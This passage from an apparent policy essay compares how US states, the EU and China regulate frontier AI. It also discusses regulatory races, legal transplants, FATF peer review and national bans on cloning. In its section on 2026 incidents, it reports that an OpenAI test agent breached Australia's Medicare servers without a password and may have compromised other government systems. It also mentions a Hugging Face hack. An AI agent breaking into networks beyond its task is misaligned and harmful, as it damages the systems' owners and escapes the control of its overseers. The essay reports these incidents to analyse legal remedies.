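| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

SB 53 requires developers to report catastrophes, as well as any death or injury that results from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches and violations of fundamental rights even if nobody is hurt.

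Penalties are also lower in the United States. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, while New York can seek $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while the maximum in the EU is at least 3%.

California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU's law about the internal use of models. As Pistillo points out, it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from such use, so California doesn't need to show that a model was on the market.

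### Washington against the states

The Trump administration wants a single, light federal law that would override state laws on AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on such state laws but dropped it. That December the president ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" rules. The order does not cancel any state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to legislate.

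This dispute is about which level of government should make the rules, much like the one between national law and treaties. Supporters of a federal override can argue that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules, and that Californian voters shouldn't decide how a product works in Texas. But Congress has not yet agreed on a replacement for the state laws. CSIS sees them as useful experiments, since the strictest proposals failed, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, while more modest ones became law.

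The Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs affected. The court upheld the ban and rejected the argument that a state law is invalid just because it has large effects in other states. An American state can therefore use access to its market much as the EU does, unless Congress stops it.

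Three major federal bills were pending in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. They were Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which might be too late to prevent an accident during internal testing. The SAFE AI Act, the closest match to the Medicare breach, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

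For now, federal oversight before release is voluntary. Five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to let a government centre test their models.

### China's binding rules

China began regulating AI services before the EU did. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by rules on synthetic media in January 2023 and on generative AI that August. A company whose public chatbot could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

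These are real controls that officials can apply before a product reaches the public, which American state laws do not allow. However, much of the assessment concerns political content, and the rules cover catastrophic accidents in less depth. In January 2026 an amended Cybersecurity Law called for stronger monitoring of AI risks, but only in general terms.

The generative AI rules also reach foreign companies through market access. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and the Cyberspace Administration can have noncompliant foreign services blocked. But they exclude research and internal use that does not serve the Chinese public. If a Chinese developer's test agent broke into a foreign network, these rules would probably not apply, though China's cybersecurity or criminal law might.

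### What each state could do about the 2026 incidents

OpenAI told Australia that its agent had breached Medicare 83 days after it happened. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. Prime Minister Albanese said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The agent may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

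The EU's code would arguably have required an earlier report, since it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If those five days had begun when OpenAI's team recorded the incident on 12 August, the report would have been due on 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which has no duty to protect Australian systems. California's reporting rules probably did not apply because nobody was hurt, and those of New York and Illinois were not yet in force.

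Australia had few good options. In a criminal case, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. The government could have sued for damages, but OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent took personal information, so it would have been hard to show a large loss. Australia's best way to put pressure on OpenAI would be to make its access to Australian customers conditional on compliance with the country's planned AI law, but that law is not due until 2027.

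California was in a much stronger position after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the company and sued it there on 16 November, 118 days after it disclosed the attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing dangerous models without necessary safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Both claims concern what the company knew and said, so California does not have to prove that an AI agent had a guilty mind.

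Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

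Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Such an order could protect people far outside California, since it would apply where OpenAI develops its models. Australia could gain more from the order than from its own law, but it has no say in whether California sues or what settlement the state accepts. The suit could also take years, and a new generation of models may appear before any judgment.

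### Strengths and limits

National law is usually faster than a treaty, but the difference varies. California passed SB 53 about a year after its governor had vetoed a stricter bill. The EU first proposed an AI Act in April 2021 and took more than five years to reach enforceable rules for general-purpose models. It revised the Act much more quickly. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted them the following July.

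That revision postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after such images from the chatbot Grok led to an EU investigation of the platform X.

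Courts and inspectors are a major advantage of national law, but a regulator needs enough staff to use its powers. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the EU AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

Foreign developers that publish their model weights are especially hard to control. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone in Italy with suitable hardware could get a copy elsewhere and run it. A regulator can still act against local companies that use such a model, but it cannot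 recall every copy. American export controls generally do not cover technology that is already public.

National law has even less reach over secret government projects abroad. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a foreign state is normally immune from other countries' courts. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a suit by a man in Maryland who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware. American law allows some suits against foreign states for injuries, but the court held that the whole wrong must take place in the United States, and much of this one had taken place abroad.

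A state that applies its laws abroad also risks retaliation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations, in his view, discriminated against American companies. The EU depends on American chips and cloud services, so such threats could make it reluctant to impose a large fine. China responded to American chip controls with its own export rules, announcing in October 2025 that foreign companies would need a licence to export certain products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, which are important in electronics. In November it suspended those rules for a year as part of a truce in which the United States suspended some of its export restrictions.

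## Does competition between states weaken their rules?

A government may weaken its own rules to attract companies or keep the ones it has. If other governments respond by loosening theirs, the result is a regulatory race to the bottom. They may all end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted.

*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) gives two conditions for a regulatory race between governments. First, companies must move across borders because regulations differ. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, in which a company chooses its location, structure or product design to fall under weaker rules. Second, governments must set their rules to influence those moves. If only the first condition holds, some companies relocate but the rules don't change. If only the second holds, governments make concessions to companies that would have stayed anyway.

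### Two states and one industry

Suppose two states share an industry worth 12. If their rules are equally strict or equally lax, the industry splits evenly and each state gets 6. If only one state is lax, it draws an extra share *m* of the industry, so it gets 6 + 12*m* and the strict state gets 6 − 12*m*. But each lax regime also causes accidents that cost both states 3 apiece.

| Rules | Payoffs | If *m* = 1/12 | If *m* = 1/3 |
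|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| One lax, one strict | Lax: 3 + 12*m*; strict: 3 − 12*m* | Lax: 4; strict: 2 | Lax: 7; strict: −1 |
| Both lax | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

If its neighbour is strict, a state gets 6 by staying strict and 3 + 12*m* by being lax, so it gains from being lax only when *m* is more than 1/4. If its neighbour is lax, the state gets 3 − 12*m* by staying strict and 0 by being lax, so the threshold is the same. When *m* is above 1/4, both states loosen their rules and each gets 0, instead of the 6 it would get if both stayed strict. When *m* is below 1/4, each state does better by staying strict, even if the other does not.

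Each state compares the business it would gain, 12*m*, with the harm of 3 it would suffer at home, and ignores the harm to its neighbour. Suppose each lax regime instead did harm of 1 at home and 5 abroad. Two lax states would still end up with 0 each, but each would now loosen its rules as soon as *m* exceeded 1/12. A race therefore starts more easily when most of the damage falls abroad, as it could with an engineered pathogen or an AI agent.

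Governments have to guess how many companies would leave, and companies have a reason to exaggerate. In *Antitrust Regulation*, an account of her own research, Lamoreaux recalls a 2008 conference at which the American congressman Barney Frank said that businesses fought new financial rules by claiming the costs would force them to move. She asked whether Congress had any way of assessing such threats. Frank replied that legislators needed scholars' help with this kind of question. The 2016 survey grew out of that exchange.

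### How often both conditions hold

Carruthers and Lamoreaux reviewed research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance, and found that both conditions rarely held. Much more often, politics within each state or country produced lasting differences. The result resembled what economists call Tiebout sorting, in which places offer different mixes of taxes and services and people settle where the mix suits them. When rules did become more alike, it was usually because governments deliberately harmonised them or copied one another. Lamoreaux called even the most frequently cited race "to say the least, overstated". In that race, American states supposedly competed to offer lenient company charters after New Jersey began doing so in 1889.

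The American credit card market of the 1980s met both conditions. In 1978 the Supreme Court confirmed that a national bank could charge customers anywhere in the country the interest rate its home state allowed. South Dakota abolished its limits on consumer interest rates in February 1980 and invited banks from other states the following month. Citibank moved its credit card business there from New York. In 1981 Delaware passed a similar law that taxed more profitable banks at lower rates and required each new bank to employ at least 100 people in the state within a year.

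The Chicago Fed's *Small States Teach a Big Banking Lesson* (1988) reports that Delaware and South Dakota together accounted for about half of the growth in American banks' credit card loans between 1980 and 1987. Bank employment rose by 347% in Delaware and 75% in South Dakota, compared with 7% nationally. Banks' state and local income tax payments in Delaware rose from $2.4 million to $39.5 million.

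Other states followed. Illinois removed its limit on credit card rates in 1981, Indiana raised its limit from 18% to 21%, and Iowa abolished its own in 1984 after at least one major bank threatened to leave. Michigan kept its limit, and several of its largest banking companies set up subsidiaries in states with looser rules. Keeping a limit did little to protect a state's residents, because out-of-state banks could still lend to them at higher rates. Vanatta concludes in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* that the relocations effectively nullified state limits on interest rates across the country.

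This race depended on an unusual legal rule. The law of the bank's home state governed its loans everywhere, so a bank could move its office and keep all its customers. If the law of the customer's state had applied, a bank would have gained nothing on its New York customers by moving to Sioux Falls.

Companies sometimes respond to differences in law without starting a race. *Laws of Attraction* (Rao, Yue and Ingram, 2011) compared Walmart's plans for new stores in 3,179 places within 25 miles of a border between a state with a "right-to-work" law and a state without one. These laws weaken unions by letting workers in unionised companies refuse to pay dues. Walmart was more likely to propose stores on the right-to-work side, and more likely to open them there despite local protests, although its workers were not unionised on either side. Rao and colleagues think the company took the law as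 a sign that local politicians would be friendly to business. But Walmart's preference does not show that states passed these laws to attract it, so only the first condition clearly holds.

The evidence is mixed. Olney (2013) found support for both conditions in laws that protect employees against dismissal. Countries that weakened this protection received more foreign investment, especially of the more mobile kinds, and countries also undercut one another's standards. The larger effect on mobile investment fits the two-state game, in which *m* is larger for businesses that can easily move. Races may be a real danger for mobile industries even if they are rare overall.

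Legal scholars also disagree about whether lower standards are bad. As Swire describes the debate over environmental law, Richard Revesz and others expected competition between American states to produce laxer rules, but considered this efficient because it would allow more economic growth. Swire expected serious failures if the federal government abolished its minimum standards. Revesz's argument is more convincing when the people who benefit from an industry also bear its risks, which is not the case when pollution or a pathogen crosses a border.

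### Races to the middle and to the top

Competition can also lead states to adopt similar rules of middling quality. Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, gives four reasons why American states prefer laws that many other states already have. They can see how such a law has worked elsewhere, companies like familiar rules, compatible rules make it easier to do business across state lines, and a state with a mainstream law is less likely to provoke federal intervention. A mediocre but popular law can therefore crowd out a better one that few states have tried.

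State laws on frontier AI fit this pattern fairly well. The New York and Illinois laws resemble California's, and the threat of a federal override gives legislators a reason to avoid unusual rules. But this convergence has limits, since Illinois went further by requiring annual audits.

Companies sometimes prefer stricter rules. *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law* (Eldar and Magnolfi, 2020) examined where American companies incorporated between 1995 and 2013. Most companies disliked laws that protect managers from takeovers and lawsuits, and Delaware, the leading state for incorporation, would have lost business by adopting them. Companies need money from investors, who have good reason to want protection against bad managers. People in other countries who might be harmed by an AI accident have no such influence over where a developer does business.

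A government can even make its rules too strict. In a model by Im and McLaren, countries set labour standards higher than is best for the world as a whole, because foreign consumers bear part of the cost through higher prices.

The best-known process by which competition makes rules stricter is the "California effect", which the political scientist David Vogel described in *Trading Up* (1995). California set strict limits on car exhaust, and manufacturers met them so they could sell in its large market. Once a manufacturer had paid to develop cleaner cars, it had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere, and could even gain from them if its competitors were behind. German carmakers already met American standards for their exports, so they had less to lose than their French and Italian competitors when the European Community tightened its own limits in the 1980s. The standards eventually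 spread beyond rich countries. Reason's *Regulatory Races*, summarising a 2013 study by the environmental scientist Eri Saikawa, reports that 65 countries, 34 of them developing, had chosen to regulate car emissions.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, extended this idea to the European Union. Under the "Brussels effect", companies follow EU rules worldwide even though governments outside the EU don't require them to. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study the political economy of AI regulation, give the recent example of Apple, which switched its phones to USB-C chargers everywhere after the EU made them compulsory.

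Bradford gave five conditions for the effect:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The government has enough expertise and power to enforce its rules.
- It is willing to make them stricter than other countries' rules.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than to something mobile, such as capital.
- Making one version of a product for the whole world is cheaper or easier than making several.

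The fourth condition explains why competition between states weakened credit card rules. South Dakota competed for banks, which could move, while the EU regulates sales to its 450 million residents, most of whom will stay.

### Early predictions for AI

In August 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that companies would follow parts of the EU's planned AI rules outside the EU and that other governments would copy them. They thought large American technology companies were especially likely to follow the rules abroad if the law classed their products as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and the European Commission's original draft had no chapter on general-purpose models.

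Four years later, nobody can properly test the central prediction yet, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The evidence on general-purpose models is mixed. A developer that sells in the EU cannot escape the Act by moving from Paris to San Francisco. It can comply, evade the law or keep its product out of the EU.

Some companies have held products back, at least for a while. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay several new features in the EU, including its AI assistant tools, and blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. The tools reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a planned model that could handle images as well as text, because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. Its main complaint was about privacy law and the use of Europeans' data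 for training. So neither case is good evidence about the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models started only in August 2025.

Threats to leave altogether have been less serious. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

These cases cast doubt on Bradford's fifth condition. A carmaker needs a different engine to sell a dirtier car elsewhere, but an AI company can switch off a feature in one region with a few changes to its software. Safety work on the underlying model is harder to divide by region. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe, it doesn't need to repeat the tests for Brazil, and users in both places benefit when it fixes a flaw. The Brussels effect may therefore be weak for rules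 about features and stronger for rules about how a developer tests and secures its models. But a company that keeps a model for its own use, or sells it only outside Europe, can avoid much of this work.

### Why the EU delayed its rules

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months for systems used in areas such as hiring, and by a year for those built into regulated products. The delay could be read as a sign of a regulatory race. Mario Draghi had warned in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that complex rules were holding back technology companies. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

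Missing technical standards were also a practical reason for the delay. Companies that follow official standards are legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems, only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Under the original date, companies would have had to meet the high-risk rules without knowing exactly what regulators would accept.

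Both explanations are probably partly true, since a government that cared less about competitiveness might have kept the deadline and issued temporary guidance. Raposo (2026) criticises the Act from the other direction in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, because she thinks it demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the changes more cosmetic than real, despite the official language about competitiveness, and says the EU has mainly bought itself time.

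The details do not fit a race to the bottom well. The EU kept its duties for general-purpose models and began enforcing them in August 2026 as planned, although the companies' letter had asked for a pause on these too. The amending law simplified the duties of smaller organisations, but it also banned sexual deepfakes and, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes, added restrictions on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. If the EU postpones the high-risk rules again after the standards are ready, competition will be a more convincing explanation.

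### Do strict rules drive developers away?

The industry has objections to regulation besides the risk of relocation. Compliance takes money and engineers' time, which is a greater burden for small companies than for large ones. Unclear rules can deter investors, and delays matter because a model may be out of date within months. When California was considering a stricter safety bill in 2024, OpenAI warned that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill "a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

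There is little evidence so far that safety laws have made leading developers move. OpenAI still had its headquarters in San Francisco more than ten months after SB 53, the milder law that California passed instead, took effect. Leading laboratories depend on a small number of researchers, many of whom live near one another, which probably keeps *m* low. Europe had few leading AI companies before the AI Act, so the Act can't be the main cause of its weakness in AI. But SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report, and a law that required a long approval process for each new model would give them a much stronger reason to move.

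Data centres are easier to relocate than researchers, because companies can build them wherever they find land and electricity. A state that set safety rules for large training runs on its own territory could therefore lose those runs to a neighbour, as New York lost its credit card business. Market access rules would not fully solve this problem if the developer used the model only internally.

In their academic article *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri and colleagues argue that governments face a trade-off. If countries tolerate differences between their rules, companies can exploit the gaps. If each country insists on its own rules to close the gaps, companies must build separate products or leave some markets, which raises costs and slows the spread of useful technology. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that groups of like-minded countries may harmonise their rules to avoid both problems,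 but they expect conflicting national interests to push states towards isolation.

A 2025 analysis considered a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. It predicted "strategic fragmentation", in which countries keep control of what they consider vital, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate selectively elsewhere. The greatest danger it identified was that rules might converge at a low level because companies had persuaded governments everywhere to want little regulation, which could happen without any company relocating. At the time, the United States had just withdrawn several federal safety measures. The American state laws and the EU's enforcement since then suggest that this convergence has not yet happened.

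### Races for strategic advantage

Governments may also loosen their rules because they want their country to develop a technology before a rival does, even if no company would move abroad. For example, American developers are unlikely to relocate to China, but American officials may still believe that safety rules would let Chinese developers catch up.

The same game can describe this motive. Suppose the industry always splits evenly, so *m* is zero, but a state that is lax while its rival is strict gains a military or commercial lead worth *L*, and the rival loses the same amount. The lax state then gets 3 + *L* and the strict one gets 3 − *L*. If *L* exceeds 3, both will loosen their rules, so neither gains the lead and each ends up with 0.

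The remedies differ, however. A country that fears losing companies can apply its rules to everything sold in its market, wherever the developer is based. Those rules don't reach a rival's military projects or the models it never exports. Chip export controls are a sign of strategic rivalry, because they cost American chipmakers sales, which would make little sense if the United States only wanted to attract business.

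Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation fails to achieve it because the policy depends on three false assumptions.

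The first is that a country can keep its lead. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country takes on lasting risk for a brief advantage. But benchmark gaps can understate a real lead, and in late 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones. A few months might matter a great deal if AI were speeding up its own development.

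The second assumption is that regulation seriously slows innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. He draws partly on research on environmental regulation, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that the rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That research mostly concerns established industries and may be a poor guide to rules designed to slow or stop dangerous work. Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets. This is hard to reconcile with the United States, which has few federal AI rules and attracts by far the most private investment in AI, though its lead has many other causes.

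The third is that moving faster makes a country safer overall. Abiri expects unregulated development to help hostile states and criminals spread disinformation and launch cyberattacks in the near term, and later to make biological weapons easier to obtain. In the longer term, he fears that countries will deploy systems they can't control. This is his most persuasive argument, because much of the harm would fall on the country that deregulated. In terms of the game, he is arguing that governments underestimate the harm at home, which is set at 3. If the true figure were higher than *L*, a state would do better to keep its rules even if its rival abandoned them.

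Governments have not simply loosened their rules to compete. China, which has as much reason to compete as the United States, has kept adding binding rules on AI, though these focus on public services and political content and may do little to slow the development of powerful models. Competition could also have prevented stricter laws. This is hard to measure because researchers can count the rules a government repeals but not those it never proposes.

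## Can states converge by copying each other's laws?

Competition is only one reason laws in different countries become more alike. Legislators also copy foreign laws because it saves them work, because a law seems to have succeeded elsewhere, or because a powerful country wants them to. If enough states copied a good rule, they could control a shared risk without negotiating a treaty. But the rule would have to work in legal systems it was not designed for, and the states where the danger lies would have to copy it too.

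### Legal transplants

A legal transplant is a rule or institution that moves from one legal system to another. Watson (1974) argued in *Legal Transplants* that lawmakers borrow much of what they enact, and that a society's laws do not usually grow out of its own circumstances.

The French civil code of 1804 is a famous example of a law that spread between states. Graziadei (2006) recounts in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions* that Napoleon's conquests took the code to the Netherlands, parts of Germany and Poland, where it applied in untranslated French. It outlasted his defeat. Italy's code of 1865 was largely a translation, and Haiti, Bolivia and the Dominican Republic copied the French text closely after independence.

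Legrand (1997), in *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’*, objected that a rule's meaning depends on the culture of the people who interpret it, so only "a meaningless form of words" can move to another country. The history of the French code partly supports him. French courts turned a provision about damage caused by things in a person's custody into a broad system of strict liability, while Italy and the Netherlands did not. Carvalho, in *Law, language, and knowledge*, cites a newer example from the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, in which a European directive on consumer contracts brought the continental principle of good faith into British contract law. Teubner called such a rule a "legal irritant" because it changes the law around it and acquires a new meaning itself.

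Watson agreed that a borrowed rule changes when another legal system adopts it, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Graziadei points out that some countries apply the same law in several languages, which would be impossible if legal meaning could not be translated.

States that copy a law to manage a shared risk need it to lead to similar behaviour. A ban on implanting a cloned embryo leaves less to interpret than a duty to take "reasonable" precautions, which depends heavily on local courts. How a country adopts a law also matters. Across 49 countries, those that had adapted a foreign law, or whose people already knew its basic principles, had more effective legal institutions than those that received it without either advantage.

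### Why governments copy

Political scientists call this process diffusion. In *Introduction*, an article on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) define it as occurring when a government's decision depends systematically on what other governments have already chosen. Similar laws alone do not prove diffusion, since several governments may be reacting to the same event. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett describe four mechanisms of diffusion.

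| Mechanism | Why a government copies | What evidence would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Results elsewhere change its beliefs about what works | Successful policies spread faster than failed ones |
| Emulation | Respected states have the policy, so it seems the proper thing to do | The policy spreads whether or not it succeeds |
| Competition | It fears losing investment or exports | It follows its economic rivals, not the most powerful states |
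| Coercion | A stronger state or a lender changes the costs of refusing | States that depend most on the stronger party adopt first |

A dominant country can coerce others without an explicit threat by choosing a standard that leaves them worse off if they ignore it, as happened with the Basel Accord on bank capital. Governments also learn from each other, but Simmons and colleagues note that officials often look only at a few famous successes, and that governments can draw the wrong lesson from them.

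### Tools for aligning laws

States can also align their laws deliberately. A model law is a text that an expert body drafts for legislatures to enact, with changes if they wish. The UN's trade law commission published one on commercial arbitration in 1985, and more than 90 states have based legislation on it. This method suits arbitration because each country benefits from rules that foreign businesses already know.

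Technical standards supply details that statutes leave out, such as how to test a product. World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A standards body can therefore align many countries' rules without a new treaty, although companies often have a large role in writing the standards.

Under mutual recognition, states keep different rules but accept each other's approvals. In 1979 the European Court of Justice held that Germany could not exclude a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol, because the drink was lawful in France. The EU and the United States also rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. Mutual recognition saves regulators work but exposes each country to the other's mistakes. For a dangerous technology, states would first need to agree on a minimum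 standard, because otherwise developers could seek approval from the least careful regulator.

In peer review, officials from several countries examine another country's laws and practice. Their review can reveal that a government has copied a law without enforcing it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has developed peer review further than most bodies.

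### From recommendations to a blacklist

A group of mostly rich countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. In 1990 it issued forty recommendations, including that states make money laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The recommendations now also cover terrorist financing. They are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them through the FATF or its regional counterparts.

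Each country undergoes a mutual evaluation about once a decade. Experts from other governments and international organisations first compare its laws with the recommendations. They then visit the country to see whether banks, police and prosecutors apply those laws. The country can comment on the draft report, and the members discuss it at a plenary meeting before publication.

The FATF may put a country with serious failings on a public list. The "grey list" names countries that have promised to correct their failings under increased monitoring. The FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* urges all countries to apply extra checks to transactions with countries on the "black list" and, in the most serious cases, to take countermeasures such as restricting those transactions. The FATF's founders chose not to use blacklists, but in June 2000 the organisation published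 its first, naming 15 jurisdictions, including Russia, Israel and the Bahamas. By October 2006 it had removed all 15.

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that blacklisting countries significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. Morse attributes this to international banks moving money away from listed countries. In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, she adds that banks in those countries then lobbied their own governments for stricter laws.

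Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) questioned this explanation in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*. Later statistical work with a fuller record of listings found no significant link between listing and cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks consult many competing lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, so they may learn little from the FATF's judgement of a whole country.

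These findings differ more on why listing works than on whether it works. Governments may change their laws because they expect listing to harm them financially, even if it would do little harm. That expectation is enough to get a statute passed, but a government that only wants to get off a list has less reason to enforce the law afterwards.

It is much less clear that the new laws reduce money laundering. Criminals hide what they launder, so nobody can measure the total before and after a reform. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered money. The FATF found in its own 2022 review that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that many had trouble making them effective.

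An experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman shows how far practice can differ from law. International standards require firms that set up companies for clients to identify the real owner. Posing as consultants, the researchers emailed more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Mentioning the international rules made no difference. Firms in tax havens, which had faced years of pressure, followed the standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

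The last result suggests that outside pressure can change behaviour as well as statutes. But the FATF's influential members applied that pressure mainly to small states, which could not put comparable pressure on the United States. This problem would be worse for any peer review of frontier AI, because the leading developers are in the most powerful countries.

### Cloning without a treaty

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, which would create a child with nearly the same genes as an existing person. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty to ban it.

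The negotiations failed over research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo for its stem cells and never implant it. The United States, Costa Rica and many others wanted to ban both reproductive and research cloning. Belgium, Britain, China and others wanted to let each country decide whether to allow research cloning. In November 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the talks, and the following year governments gave up on a treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on states to ban all human cloning that was incompatible with human dignity, but didn't make clear whether this included research cloning. Britain voted against the declaration and continued to allow research cloning.

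National legislatures could ban reproductive cloning without settling this dispute. In November 2001 a British court ruled that the country's fertility law did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament passed a ban within three weeks. Japan had already made reproductive cloning punishable by up to ten years in prison, and France later set a maximum of thirty. The United States still has no federal ban. The House twice voted to prohibit both kinds of cloning, but the Senate did not agree, largely because of the same dispute over research.

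Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that future generations can inherit. A regional treaty, the Council of Europe's 1997 bioethics convention, prohibits it, and a 1998 protocol to the treaty bans reproductive cloning. About thirty states have ratified the convention, but Britain and Germany have not joined. National prohibitions are much more widespread. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. None of the 106 explicitly allowed it.

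### What the patchwork missed

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with an edited genome was born later. China's health ministry had prohibited such work since 2003, but its rules carried no specific criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court also found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics documents.

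China then made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a specific crime. Since March 2021, it has carried a prison sentence of up to three years in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones. The change brought China closer to countries that already had criminal bans, but it came after the three births. Foreign bans did not prevent those births because He Jiankui did the work in China.

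A gap between countries' laws had already mattered in a 2016 fertility case. The New York doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy from an embryo that combined the parents' DNA with a donor's mitochondria, which carry a small set of their own genes. Congress had barred American regulators from considering applications for embryos with heritable changes, so they could not approve the procedure. Zhang's team made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, which had no specific law on the technique.

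The shared norm has probably had some effect even where the law was unclear. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he has not reported any pregnancy.

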